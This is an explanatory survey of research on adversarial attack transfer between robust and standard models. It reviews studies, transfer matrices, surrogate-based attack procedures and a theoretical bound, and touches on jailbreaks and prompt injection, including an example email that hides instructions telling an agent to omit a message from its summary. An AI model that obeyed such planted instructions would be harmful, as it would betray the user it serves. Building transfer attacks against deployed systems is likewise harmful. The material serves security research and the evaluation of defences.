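# Do attacks found on robust AI models transfer to weak ones more than the reverse?

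## What attack transfer is and what an asymmetry would mean

An attack transfers when it is built against one machine-learning model and also works on another. Transfer matters because most attackers cannot look inside the model they want to break. A company may keep its model's parameters private, but attackers can download an open-weight model, develop attacks on it, and then try them on the private one. Researchers have known since 2013 that this sometimes works. They know less about whether attacks found on a robust model work on a weak one more reliably than the reverse. The question reached a wide audience when *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported such an asymmetry in a public competition to hijack AI agents.

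Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, making a few thousand pixels slightly lighter or darker in a photo of a cat can lead a classifier to label it "toaster", though a person still sees a cat. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer who gets the ending by asking for a quiz on the last chapter has jailbroken it.

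A prompt injection hides an attacker's instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in, and a marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark another message as read and leave it out of the summary. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to applications combining untrusted text and trusted instructions in a single prompt.

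### Why an attack carries over

The simplest example is in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), which shows two basic classifiers, each trained on a different set of handwritten 3s and 7s. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and the two learn similar weights. An attacker who wants to push either one from "3" to "7" would therefore darken mostly the same pixels. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on the same cues.

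A short calculation makes this more exact for neural networks. It adapts an approximation from Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*. A model's gradient at an image records how fast its confidence in the right answer changes as each pixel changes. An attacker computes the gradient of one model, f, and takes a small step of length ε against it. (Epsilon is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make.) The confidence of a second model, g, then falls by roughly

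ε × ‖∇g‖ × cos θ

where ‖∇g‖ is the length of g's gradient, or how sensitive g is to small changes, and θ is the angle between the two gradients, or how far the two models rely on the same cues. Now swap the roles. The angle stays the same, and f's sensitivity replaces g's. To this approximation, then, any lopsidedness between two models comes from how sensitive each one is as a target, and none of it from how similar they are. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already made the point in words: similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain why A's attacks work on B when B's fail on A.

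Text cannot be changed in small steps in quite this sense, but jailbreaks also transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that an automated system optimised against Llama-3-70B and that also worked on OPT-125m, which has over 500 times fewer parameters.

### Sources, targets and success rates

The source model is the one on which someone finds or optimises an attack, and the target model is the one on which they then try it. A surrogate is a source model that the attacker picks because they have access to it but not to the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers, one hosted by Amazon and one by Google, and used the answers to train simple surrogates. Attack images built on those surrogates fooled Amazon's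 classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attacks in a fixed set, that succeed against a model. A transfer matrix is a table of these rates, with source models as rows and target models as columns. Each diagonal cell shows a model's ASR against attacks found on that same model.

Researchers disagree about which attacks to count when calculating a transfer rate, and the choice can change the answer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counts every attack built on the source model, including those that failed there. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin and colleagues, 2016) counts only the attacks that fooled the source. Suppose an attacker builds 100 images and 20 of them fool the source. If the target model is fooled by 15 of those 20 and by 10 of the other 80, the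 transfer rate is 25% by Su's method (25 of 100) and 75% by Kurakin's (15 of 20).

Counting only attacks that succeed on their source model favours robust sources. Few attacks succeed on a robust source, so the filter keeps a small set of strong ones, whereas it keeps nearly every attack from a weak source. A matrix built this way shows how well successful attacks transfer but omits how much effort it took to find them, which matters to an attacker with limited time.

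### What "robust" means

A robust model resists more attacks from a stated set than a weak model does when each is attacked directly. An attack transfers downward when it is found on the more robust of two models and also works on the less robust one. Upward transfer is from the less robust model to the more robust one.

Developers usually make image classifiers robust through adversarial training. They attack the model partway through training, add the resulting images to the training data with their correct labels, and repeat this as the model changes. Stronger attacks during training produce a more robust model. Vassilev and colleagues note that the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images and that the repeated attacks make training expensive. A larger perturbation budget during training gives a more robust model of the same architecture, so researchers studying transfer can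 vary robustness while keeping much else the same.

Robustness is harder to measure in chat models and agents, because a low ASR can have causes that have little to do with resistance. One is that the model can't carry out the attack. On WASP, a test of web agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not finish what the attacker wanted. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) recounts that WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence". Scoring rules can also count incompetence as resistance. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), the strict check in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, counts an agent as having resisted if it obeys the attacker but sends the money to the wrong account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that blanket refusals can also lower the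 ASR while masking an inability to handle complex tasks. With image classifiers, incompetence seems to have the opposite effect. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks transferred most easily on the task its models handled worst.

The other cause is a lack of effort by attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team circumvented 13 published defences, which had looked robust against earlier attacks, by designing attacks to fit each one. In an open competition, participants choose where to spend their time, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that the resulting uneven effort makes the rates they report a poor measure of security in real use. However, they found no clear link between a model's ASR and the number of people who attacked it.

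An agent that is merely clumsy will look robust as a target, wherever the attacks were found. It may also mislead as a source, because the few attacks that beat it may be the ones with the simplest demands, which probably work on more capable agents too. That pattern would look just like downward transfer.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Attacks from robust models transfer better" can be an answer to any of these:

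1. Is the robust-to-weak rate higher than the weak-to-robust rate?
2. With the target held fixed, does a robust source yield better attacks than a weak one?
3. Does transfer exceed what the target's own vulnerability already predicts?

A hypothetical matrix shows how the answers can differ. It uses four separate models, two as sources and two as targets, so no attack is tested on the model it was found on.

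| | Robust target | Weak target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust source | 10% | 40% |
| Weak source | 20% | 80% |

The weak source is the better choice for attacking either target, even though downward transfer, at 40%, is twice as high as upward transfer, at 20%. Comparing only those two rates would suggest the opposite. On the robust target, 20% of attacks from the weak source transfer, compared with 10% from the robust source. On the weak target, the rates are 80% and 40%.

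Attacks from either source succeed four times as often on the weak target as on the robust one, but attacks found on the robust source succeed only half as often as those found on the weak one. Multiplying the two factors gives robust-to-weak transfer a twofold advantage over the reverse, which is all of the apparent advantage. These factors reproduce every cell in the table, so the table gives no evidence of a special connection between a particular source and a particular target.

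Real data often show this pattern. In the matrix that Papernot and colleagues built from several kinds of digit classifier, the decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the attack images, depending on the source, and the deep network between 1% and 38%. The top figure in each range comes from attacks built on that same model; attacks from other models fooled the deep network at most about 12% of the time. Much of the variation in the matrix came from which model was attacked. The choice of test images can also raise transfer rates. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) identifies "fragile" images whose labels flip easily across a large number of models, and some images changed label under random noise not aimed at any model. A test set full of such images will show high transfer between almost any two classifiers.

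A claim that attacks from one source transfer unusually well to a target needs a baseline, such as how often attacks from unrelated sources succeed on that target. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, reports that prompts from several methods succeeded more often on the target than on the source that produced them. It interprets this as a sign of asymmetry between well-defended and poorly defended models, but the targets may just have been easier to break.

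Adam and colleagues trained pairs of small digit classifiers with the same architecture and starting weights, but with gradients of different lengths. When the lengths were 0.1 and 0.5, attacks transferred 82% of the time in both directions. When they were 0.1 and 7.0, attacks transferred 77% of the time from the less sensitive network (0.1) to the more sensitive one (7.0), and 14% of the time the other way. The paper's derivation attributes such gaps to the target, because a more sensitive target loses more confidence from the same step.

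The figures do not fit that account very well. One network in each pair kept a sensitivity of 0.1, so it never changed as a target, yet the rate against it fell from 82% to 14% as the source became more sensitive. The rate against the other network fell slightly, even though its sensitivity rose fourteenfold. This looks more like evidence that highly sensitive models make poor sources than about what makes a target vulnerable. The results also come from tiny networks under a very large perturbation budget, where an approximation for small steps hardly applies.

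Published results conflict on whether robust models are generally better sources of transfer attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites an early finding that examples strong enough to fool a robustly defended model transfer less well to other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogate models produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinary ones.

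### How the observation began

Researchers first worried about upward transfer, from weak models to robust ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that an effective defence must break transfer, because otherwise an attacker could develop attacks on an easy model and use them on a hard one. They transferred attacks from an undefended model to one protected by defensive distillation with a 100% success rate, though the attacks had to fool the source model by a wider margin than was needed for transfer between two undefended models.

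Two studies in 2018 found asymmetric transfer between ordinary image classifiers designed for accuracy. Su and colleagues took 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested all 306 pairings of a source with a different target. They described transfer as "sometimes asymmetric". For example, attacks built on VGG-16 worked very well on Inception-v2, but attacks built on Inception-v2 worked rather poorly on VGG. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap, with 59% success from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and 16% in the other direction.

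The VGG-16 example fits downward transfer for that one pair, but the pattern does not hold across all 18 models. Su's team measured robustness by how much an attacker had to distort an image. VGG-16 was on the frontier they drew between robustness and accuracy, so no more accurate model, including Inception-v2, was also more robust. AlexNet, the oldest of the 18, was the most robust, yet the VGG networks were the best sources of transferable attacks under every attack method the team tried.

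Even that ranking may depend on the set-up. In Wu's tests, VGG networks were poor sources, and multi-step attacks built on them fooled networks from other families only 11% to 27% of the time. In Su's main multi-step test, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about five times what Wu's team allowed. Wu's team also used versions of VGG with an added normalisation step. Either difference might explain why the results conflict.

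## Two large studies of image classifiers that disagree

Su's and Wu's teams compared classifiers that weren't trained to resist attacks, so their results can't show how adversarial training affects transfer. Two more recent studies used robust and standard classifiers as both sources and targets, and found that attacks transfer from robust models to standard ones much more readily than the reverse. But the studies disagree about which surrogates work better against standard models. Robust surrogates did somewhat better in one study, while standard surrogates did three to four times better in the other.

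### Small surrogates and a large budget

For *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa took standard ImageNet models of 36 architectures and trained a robust version of each. Testing every pairing would have taken too much computation, so they chose eight surrogates and sixteen targets. The surrogates were the standard and robust versions of four small models, each from a different family. The targets were both versions of eight other models, all but one of them much larger. The team made attack images from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

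The attack is called momentum integrated gradients. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, designed it to carry over between two kinds of network that process images very differently. A basic attack computes the surrogate's gradient at the image itself. This one averages the gradient over a range of brightness levels:

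1. Make 20 copies of the image, from nearly black up to full brightness.
2. Compute the gradient for each copy, average the 20 results, and multiply each pixel's average by that pixel's brightness. This gives the integrated gradient, an estimate of how much each pixel contributed to the model's output.
3. Rescale the result and add it to a running total from earlier rounds. The running total is the "momentum", and it keeps the attack moving in a steady direction.
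4. Make every pixel slightly lighter or darker, depending on whether its total is positive or negative.
5. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than 16/255 from its original value, then start again with the altered image.

In symbols, the integrated gradient for pixel i of an image x is

xᵢ × (1/20) × Σ ∂f(kx/20)/∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1 to 20

where f is the model's output and kx/20 is the copy at k twentieths of full brightness. The extra copies make the attack slow. It took about seven times as long as a basic 20-step attack.

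The results below are the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Attacks from robust surrogates | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Attacks from standard surrogates | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made on robust surrogates did more damage to both robust and weak targets. The difference is larger for robust targets. Their lower starting accuracy can't explain this, because the same eight models appear in both rows.

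Starting accuracy does matter for comparisons across the columns. *Defense That Attacks* treats the 13.16% as a sign that robust models are especially vulnerable to each other. But attacks from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust and standard targets by almost the same number of percentage points, 51.2 and 51.7, so the robust targets' lower starting accuracy explains the whole gap between 13.16% and 26.58% when the drop is measured in points. When the drop is measured as a share of the images each group had classified correctly, starting accuracy explains only about a third of the gap, because robust targets lost 80% of their correct answers and standard targets lost 66%. The share is probably the fairer measure, since an attack can't fool a model about an image the model already gets wrong.

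The robust surrogate has a modest but fairly consistent advantage against standard targets. Attacks made on it did more damage than attacks made on the standard version of the same architecture in 27 of 32 pairings. Four of the five exceptions involved a surrogate and target with related designs, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. In the fifth, the two versions were less than two points apart.

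Awad's team suggests that robust models rely on features that many models share. In a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 depended mostly on the head, body and legs, while the standard version depended more on feather texture and background. An attack that disrupts the bird's shape should therefore fool more models than one that disrupts its feather texture. The idea is plausible, but a few example images aren't enough to test it.

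### Nine attacks and 181 models

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) used 181 existing classifiers instead of training their own. Some classify photographs from ImageNet, and the others classify tiny images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The robust models, which the team calls "defended", come from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by how well they resist direct attack. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. For each image collection, the team chose three robust surrogates: the least robust model available, the median and the most robust.

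They tried nine attacks, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is a quarter of the one in *Defense That Attacks*.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost in each study. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over the nine attacks, and those for robust sources use the median robust surrogate.

| Source and target | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 |
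|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to standard (downward) | 51.70 | 20.85 | 8.16 |
| Standard to robust (upward) | 16.23 | 2.54 | 1.70 |
| Standard to standard | 45.40 | 71.43 | 33.21 |
| Robust to robust | 51.16 | 9.00 | 4.22 |

Downward transfer is higher than upward transfer in all three columns. The studies disagree about standard targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that standard surrogates lowered these targets' accuracy by 71.43 points on CIFAR-10, against 20.85 for the median robust surrogate. On ImageNet the figures were 33.21 and 8.16. In 17 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, standard surrogates did more damage to standard targets than any of the three robust surrogates did.

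Both studies count every attack image, including those that failed to fool the surrogate, so neither result can come from keeping only the strongest attacks on robust sources.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

Robust surrogates worked better against robust targets in both studies. In Fenaux and colleagues, the nine attacks added 3.5 times as much error on CIFAR-10 with the median robust surrogate as with standard surrogates, and 2.5 times as much on ImageNet. The few exceptions came from two weak attacks, which added at most 1.5 points of error to robust targets on the datasets where the exceptions occurred. The team concludes that attackers do best when they use a robust surrogate for a robust target and a standard surrogate for a standard target.

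*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found the same pattern on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Averaged over eleven attacks, standard surrogates fooled a standard target 35.19 percentage points more often than robust surrogates did. Robust surrogates fooled robust targets 6.42 points more often than standard surrogates did, but success rates against robust targets were still low, at most about 14%.

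Earlier evaluations used only standard surrogates, which made robust models look safer than they were. With standard surrogates, the most damaging of the nine attacks added 4.61 points of error to robust CIFAR-10 models. With robust surrogates, the most damaging one added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. Fenaux and colleagues put the underestimate on ImageNet at a factor of 2.15. The robust CIFAR-10 models still classified about 70% of the images correctly under the most damaging attack.

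The ImageNet factor comes from modeling attack and defense as a game. The defender chooses whether to deploy a robust or a standard model, and the attacker chooses an attack and a surrogate without knowing the defender's choice. With the attack held fixed, revealing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, but never by more than 1.04 points of accuracy. The attacker gains little from learning that a target is robust because the defender's best strategy in these games is to deploy a robust model most of the time, so the attacker could already have guessed it.

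Matching also seems to depend more on whether the surrogate is robust at all than on how robust it is. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 robust CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other robust models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks made on it transferred ranged from -0.5 to 0.5, so greater robustness did not predict better transfer. With only ten surrogates, though, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, and the test could also have missed a moderate relationship. The test also didn't cover standard targets, for which the best amount of robustness may be different.

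### The odd case of LGV

With the median robust surrogate, LGV lowered the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 models by 86 points, while none of the other eight attacks lowered it by more than 24.

Unlike most attacks, the one that *LGV* (2022) introduced changes the surrogate's weights a lot. The attacker trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way, and builds the attack on those copies. Fenaux and colleagues suspected that this extra training, which doesn't include adversarial training, undoes the surrogate's defence.

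Djilani and colleagues tested that idea by taking ten of the copies that LGV's retraining produced from a robust surrogate and attacking each with AutoAttack, a standard suite for measuring robustness. None of the copies classified any image correctly under attack. For comparison, they made ten copies with GHOST, an attack that randomly adjusts some of the surrogate's internal connections without retraining it. Those copies kept an average accuracy of 51.54%. LGV's retraining therefore turns a robust surrogate into a weak one before the attack begins.

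The table above counts LGV's results with robust surrogates as downward transfer, although LGV removes the surrogates' robustness. Without LGV, the damage from the median robust surrogate to standard CIFAR-10 targets falls from 20.85 points to 12.7, and the ratio of downward to upward transfer falls from about 8 to about 5. On ImageNet the ratio falls from 4.8 to 3.2. Downward transfer is still higher without LGV, but LGV accounts for a good part of the gap.

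When LGV started from the least robust of the three CIFAR-10 surrogates, it did much less damage to standard targets (46 points) and more to robust ones (9 points, against 6 from the median surrogate). The reason may be that retraining undid less of that model's defence, but neither team checked.

### Where the downward advantage comes from

In the previous section's hypothetical matrix, downward transfer was higher only because weak targets were easier to fool. The real figures split into the same two factors. The target factor is how much easier standard targets are to fool than robust ones, averaged over both kinds of source. The source factor is how much better attacks from robust sources transfer than attacks from standard ones, averaged over both kinds of target. Both averages are geometric means.

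| | Downward ÷ upward | Target factor | Source factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks* | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4.8 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

In Fenaux and colleagues' study, the downward advantage comes entirely from standard models being more vulnerable targets. Robust sources were no better overall than standard ones on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet. Leaving out LGV lowers the source factors further, to 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust models are better sources, which accounts for about half of the advantage.

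The vulnerability of the target explains only part of the pattern in these matrices. If each source and each target had a fixed strength, the ratio of damage on standard targets to damage on robust ones would be the same for every source. On CIFAR-10, that ratio was 28 for standard surrogates but only 2.3 for the median robust surrogate. So models with the same kind of training share something that helps attacks transfer between them. But this similarity helps transfer within each group and hinders it between groups in both directions, so it can't explain why downward transfer beats upward transfer.

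A separate experiment supports this reading. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often seven attacks transferred between a robust and a standard version of the same network, ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255. Transfer was rare in both directions. With projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that repeats small gradient steps, 5.6% of attacks transferred from the robust model to the standard one, and 0.4% transferred the other way. Transfer from robust to standard was more common for six of the seven attacks, and the rates were equal for the other.

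Wang and colleagues also propose dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack aimed directly at the target, to correct for how easy the target is to fool. They report, based on PGD, that transfer from robust to standard models is still stronger after this correction. That holds for PGD between the two ResNet-50s, but across all seven attacks, corrected transfer is higher from robust to standard for two, higher in the reverse direction for four, and tied for one. The numbers are small (0.4% is two images out of 500), so the reversals may not mean much. Still, if robust models generally produced better attacks on weak ones, that should have shown up in more than two of the seven attacks.

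### Why the studies disagree about standard targets

The damage standard surrogates did to standard targets differs by 12 points between the two ImageNet experiments (33 against 45), while the damage robust surrogates did differs by more than 43 (8 against 52). The main puzzle is therefore why robust surrogates did so well in *Defense That Attacks*. The two studies differ in their surrogates, attacks, budgets and training methods.

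Fenaux and colleagues didn't match the architectures of their robust and standard surrogates, so the standard ones might have done better just because of their architectures. Djilani and colleagues largely rule this out. For nine of their eleven attacks, they used robust and standard versions of a single large network, and the standard version did better against a standard target in all nine.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were much smaller than all but one of the targets. The robust and standard surrogates were the same size, so size gave neither a direct advantage. But a small standard model may have little in common with a large one unless their designs are related, and the exceptions among the 32 pairings are consistent with this. Settling the question would require a rerun with large surrogates.

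**Attack.** Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks, none of which was momentum integrated gradients. The choice of attack seems unlikely to matter much at small budgets, because nearly all nine gave the same ranking. The nine included AutoAttack, which was not designed for transfer.

At 16/255, the choice of attack can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that PGD attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard models only 6.2% of the time, while OPS, an attack designed for transfer, succeeded 71.9% of the time when built on the same surrogate. PGD on a robust model, Swin-B, reached 78.5%. The robust surrogate therefore looks far better than the ResNet-50 when both use PGD, but only slightly better when the ResNet-50 uses OPS. OPS on another standard model, ConvNeXt-B, reached 95.5%, higher than the robust surrogate's rate. These comparisons mix architectures, but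 they show that robust surrogates don't always transfer better at a large budget.

A larger attack budget seems to help robust surrogates more than standard ones. The best evidence comes from a test by Wang and colleagues on a system that answers questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and swapped the component that processes the image. When the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the success rate of attacks made on three robust components and tested on a standard one went from about 2% to about 30%. The success rate in the other direction stayed below 1%.

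A simple reason would be that small attacks often fail on the robust surrogate itself, which leaves little to transfer. In the same study, PGD aimed directly at four robust classifiers fooled them 14% to 42% of the time with a budget of 4/255, and 63% to 95% of the time at 16/255. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) makes the related argument that a surrogate's smoothness matters more as the budget grows.

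Wang and colleagues also warn that attacks at 16/255 may succeed by damaging the image in general, without exploiting any weakness that the models share. General damage can't fully explain the results in *Defense That Attacks*, where attacks from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 51 points, while attacks from standard surrogates with the same budget lowered it by only 16. The warning also matters more for explaining transfer than for choosing a surrogate, since an attacker may not care why an attack works.

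"Robust" also means different things in the two studies. Awad's team trained its robust models with a budget of only 2/255, using a low-compute form of adversarial training that updates the model and the attack together. The four robust surrogates kept only 7% to 14% accuracy when the team attacked them directly at 4/255. The nine RobustBench models that Djilani and colleagues used as targets kept between 25% and 60% at the same budget, against a stronger attack. By comparison, the robust surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were only slightly robust, and they would have had almost no resistance to attacks at 16/255.

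The surrogates that did well against standard targets were therefore less robust than those that did badly, and their attacks used a larger perturbation budget. The published results can't separate the two effects. Running the surrogates from *Defense That Attacks* at 4/255 would help a lot in separating them. If they still beat standard surrogates, the large budget isn't the reason, and slight robustness becomes the more likely explanation.

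## Why slightly robust image models make the best surrogates

The robust surrogates that did well against standard targets in *Defense That Attacks* were only slightly robust. In an earlier study, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) showed that attacks transfer much better from a surrogate given a small amount of adversarial training, and that the benefit shrinks when the amount is large.

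### A small dose of adversarial training

Springer's team studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Making a classifier call a cat a toaster is harder than making it call the cat anything but a cat, and targeted attacks had rarely transferred between different kinds of network. The team randomly assigned a wrong label to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The surrogates were versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of different sizes. The team ran 300 rounds of a transfer attack on each surrogate, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, and counted how often other networks gave the chosen label.

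The training budgets use a different scale, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. On this scale, an attack that changes every value in a typical ImageNet input by 16/255 has a size of about 24. The surrogate that did best against most targets had a training budget of 0.1, so it was trained to resist changes about 240 times smaller than the attacks built on it.

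| Target | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks, average | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, scan an image with small filters. ViT and the version of CLIP in this test are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them. Attacks from the standard surrogate almost never worked on the transformers, but attacks from slightly robust surrogates worked more often.

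The best training budget depends on the attack as well as the target. The table shows results for an attack that directly raises the model's score for the chosen label. With cross-entropy, a more common objective, average success against the eight convolutional networks was 12.8% with the standard surrogate, 53.5% with the surrogate trained at a budget of 0.1 and 61.2% with the one trained at a budget of 1. An attacker would therefore have trouble picking the best surrogate in advance, but either robust one would have done much better on average than the standard one.

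General damage to the image probably doesn't explain these results, even at a budget of 16/255, because it would rarely push a photograph into one chosen class out of a thousand. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend targeted attacks as a check. When they ran seven targeted attacks on a standard ResNet-50 at the same budget, the best one transferred only 11.7% of the time on average.

Slightly robust surrogates have since become common in targeted attacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) found that they gave stronger transfer in most cases, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reported a significant advantage over normal surrogates. Both used a training budget of just 0.01.

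### Features that many models share

Springer's team explains the rise and fall through features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. Some features are fragile. A faint texture, for example, may help predict the label, yet a tiny change can erase it. Standard networks use both fragile and sturdy features, and two such networks may use quite different ones. An attack can then fool the first network by altering features that the second does not use.

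With a small amount of adversarial training, a network stops relying on the most fragile features. According to the team, the features it still uses overlap with those of every standard network they tested, so an attack on the slightly robust network has to alter features the others also use. With too much adversarial training, the network also stops using many features that standard networks still rely on, and attacks built on it leave those features unchanged.

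The team tested this by looking inside the networks:

1. Take two unrelated photographs, say a dog and a bridge.
2. Alter the dog photograph, within 16/255, until the surrogate's last internal layer responds to it much as it responds to the bridge.
3. Show both images to another network and measure how similar its internal responses are.

If the surrogate and target networks use the same features, images that are similar in the surrogate should also be similar in the target. Averaged over 9,900 pairs of images, the similarity in VGG-16 was 0.33 with a standard surrogate, 0.53 with one trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at a budget of 5. In all twelve target networks, similarity rose and then fell as the training budget increased.

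This is good evidence that slightly robust networks transfer more than a label. It is weaker evidence about which features the networks share, because the test measures that overlap with an attack. If the attack works poorly on standard surrogates for some other reason, those surrogates will seem to share fewer features with other networks than they do.

### Better surrogates from stopping early

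A year earlier, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) had improved surrogates without making them robust in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*. They saved copies of ordinary classifiers throughout training and built attacks on each copy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 13/255, attacks from a partly trained ResNet-18 cut the accuracy of another ResNet-18 to 2.2%, compared with 15.6% for attacks from the fully trained version. The gains on ImageNet were generally smaller.

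Miller and Vosoughi attribute the improvement to gradients that resembled those of other models and to a less sharply curved loss. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. MobileNetV2 gained little from stopping training early, and it was the only architecture whose loss curvature didn't reach a low point partway through. Stopping early gave no benefit when the surrogate and target were both robust.

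### The rise and fall in numbers

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* studied the same two properties in surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training, using PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives average success against four standard targets, counting any wrong label as a success.

| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, standard surrogate | CIFAR-10, slightly robust | ImageNette, standard surrogate | ImageNette, slightly robust |
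|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 55% | 57% | 11% | 17% |
| 8/255 | 81% | 87% | 27% | 58% |
| 16/255 | 94% | 97% | 59% | 97% |

Slight robustness helps at every attack budget, but on ImageNette the advantage grows from about 5 percentage points at 4/255 to 38 at 16/255. For targeted attacks there at 16/255, slight robustness raises the success rate from 33% to 89%.

The fall appears in a test on commercial image-recognition services from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. At an attack budget of 8/255, attacks from the standard surrogate had an average success rate of 19%, compared with 28% from a surrogate with a training budget of 1 and 15% from one with a training budget of 5. At 16/255, the rates were 40%, 56% and 43%. The most robust surrogate was worse than the standard one at the smaller attack budget and slightly better at the larger one. This fits the disagreement between the two large studies,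 since *Defense That Attacks* used the larger attack budget on ImageNet and Fenaux and colleagues used smaller ones.

### Smoothness and similarity

**Gradient similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same image. Take an image with only two pixels. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (5, 0). Multiply matching entries and add them up, then divide by the product of the gradients' lengths:

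(3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6

If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 0.6, a tiny step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss 60% as fast as an equally long step along the target's own gradient. At a cosine of 1, the two steps would be equally effective, and at 0, the step along the surrogate's gradient would have no immediate effect on the target's loss.

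**Smoothness** describes how slowly the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian is a table of how each entry of the gradient responds to a change in each pixel. Its largest eigenvalue, σ, is the rate of change in the most sharply curved direction, so a smaller σ means a smoother model. An attack direction that also works on the target stays useful for longer on a smooth surrogate, because a rough surrogate's gradient soon changes direction and the attack can follow changes in the gradient that exist only in that model.

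Smoothness should therefore matter more for larger attacks. The team compared surrogates trained in many ways. For attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation between gradient similarity and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Together, the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success across all the targets and budgets.

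### A lower bound on transfer

The team also adapted an earlier proof that puts a floor under the probability of transfer. Here F is the surrogate and G the target:

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(c_F − ε√(2 − 2S))] / (ε − c_G)

- P(transfer) is the probability that both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one.
- α is the largest allowed probability that the attack fails on the surrogate.
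- γ_F and γ_G are the models' error rates on ordinary images.
- ε is the attack budget, measured here in the L2 norm.
- S is the lowest gradient similarity between the models on any image.
- c_F is a distance along the surrogate's gradient. An attack that moves the image less than this can't fool the surrogate.
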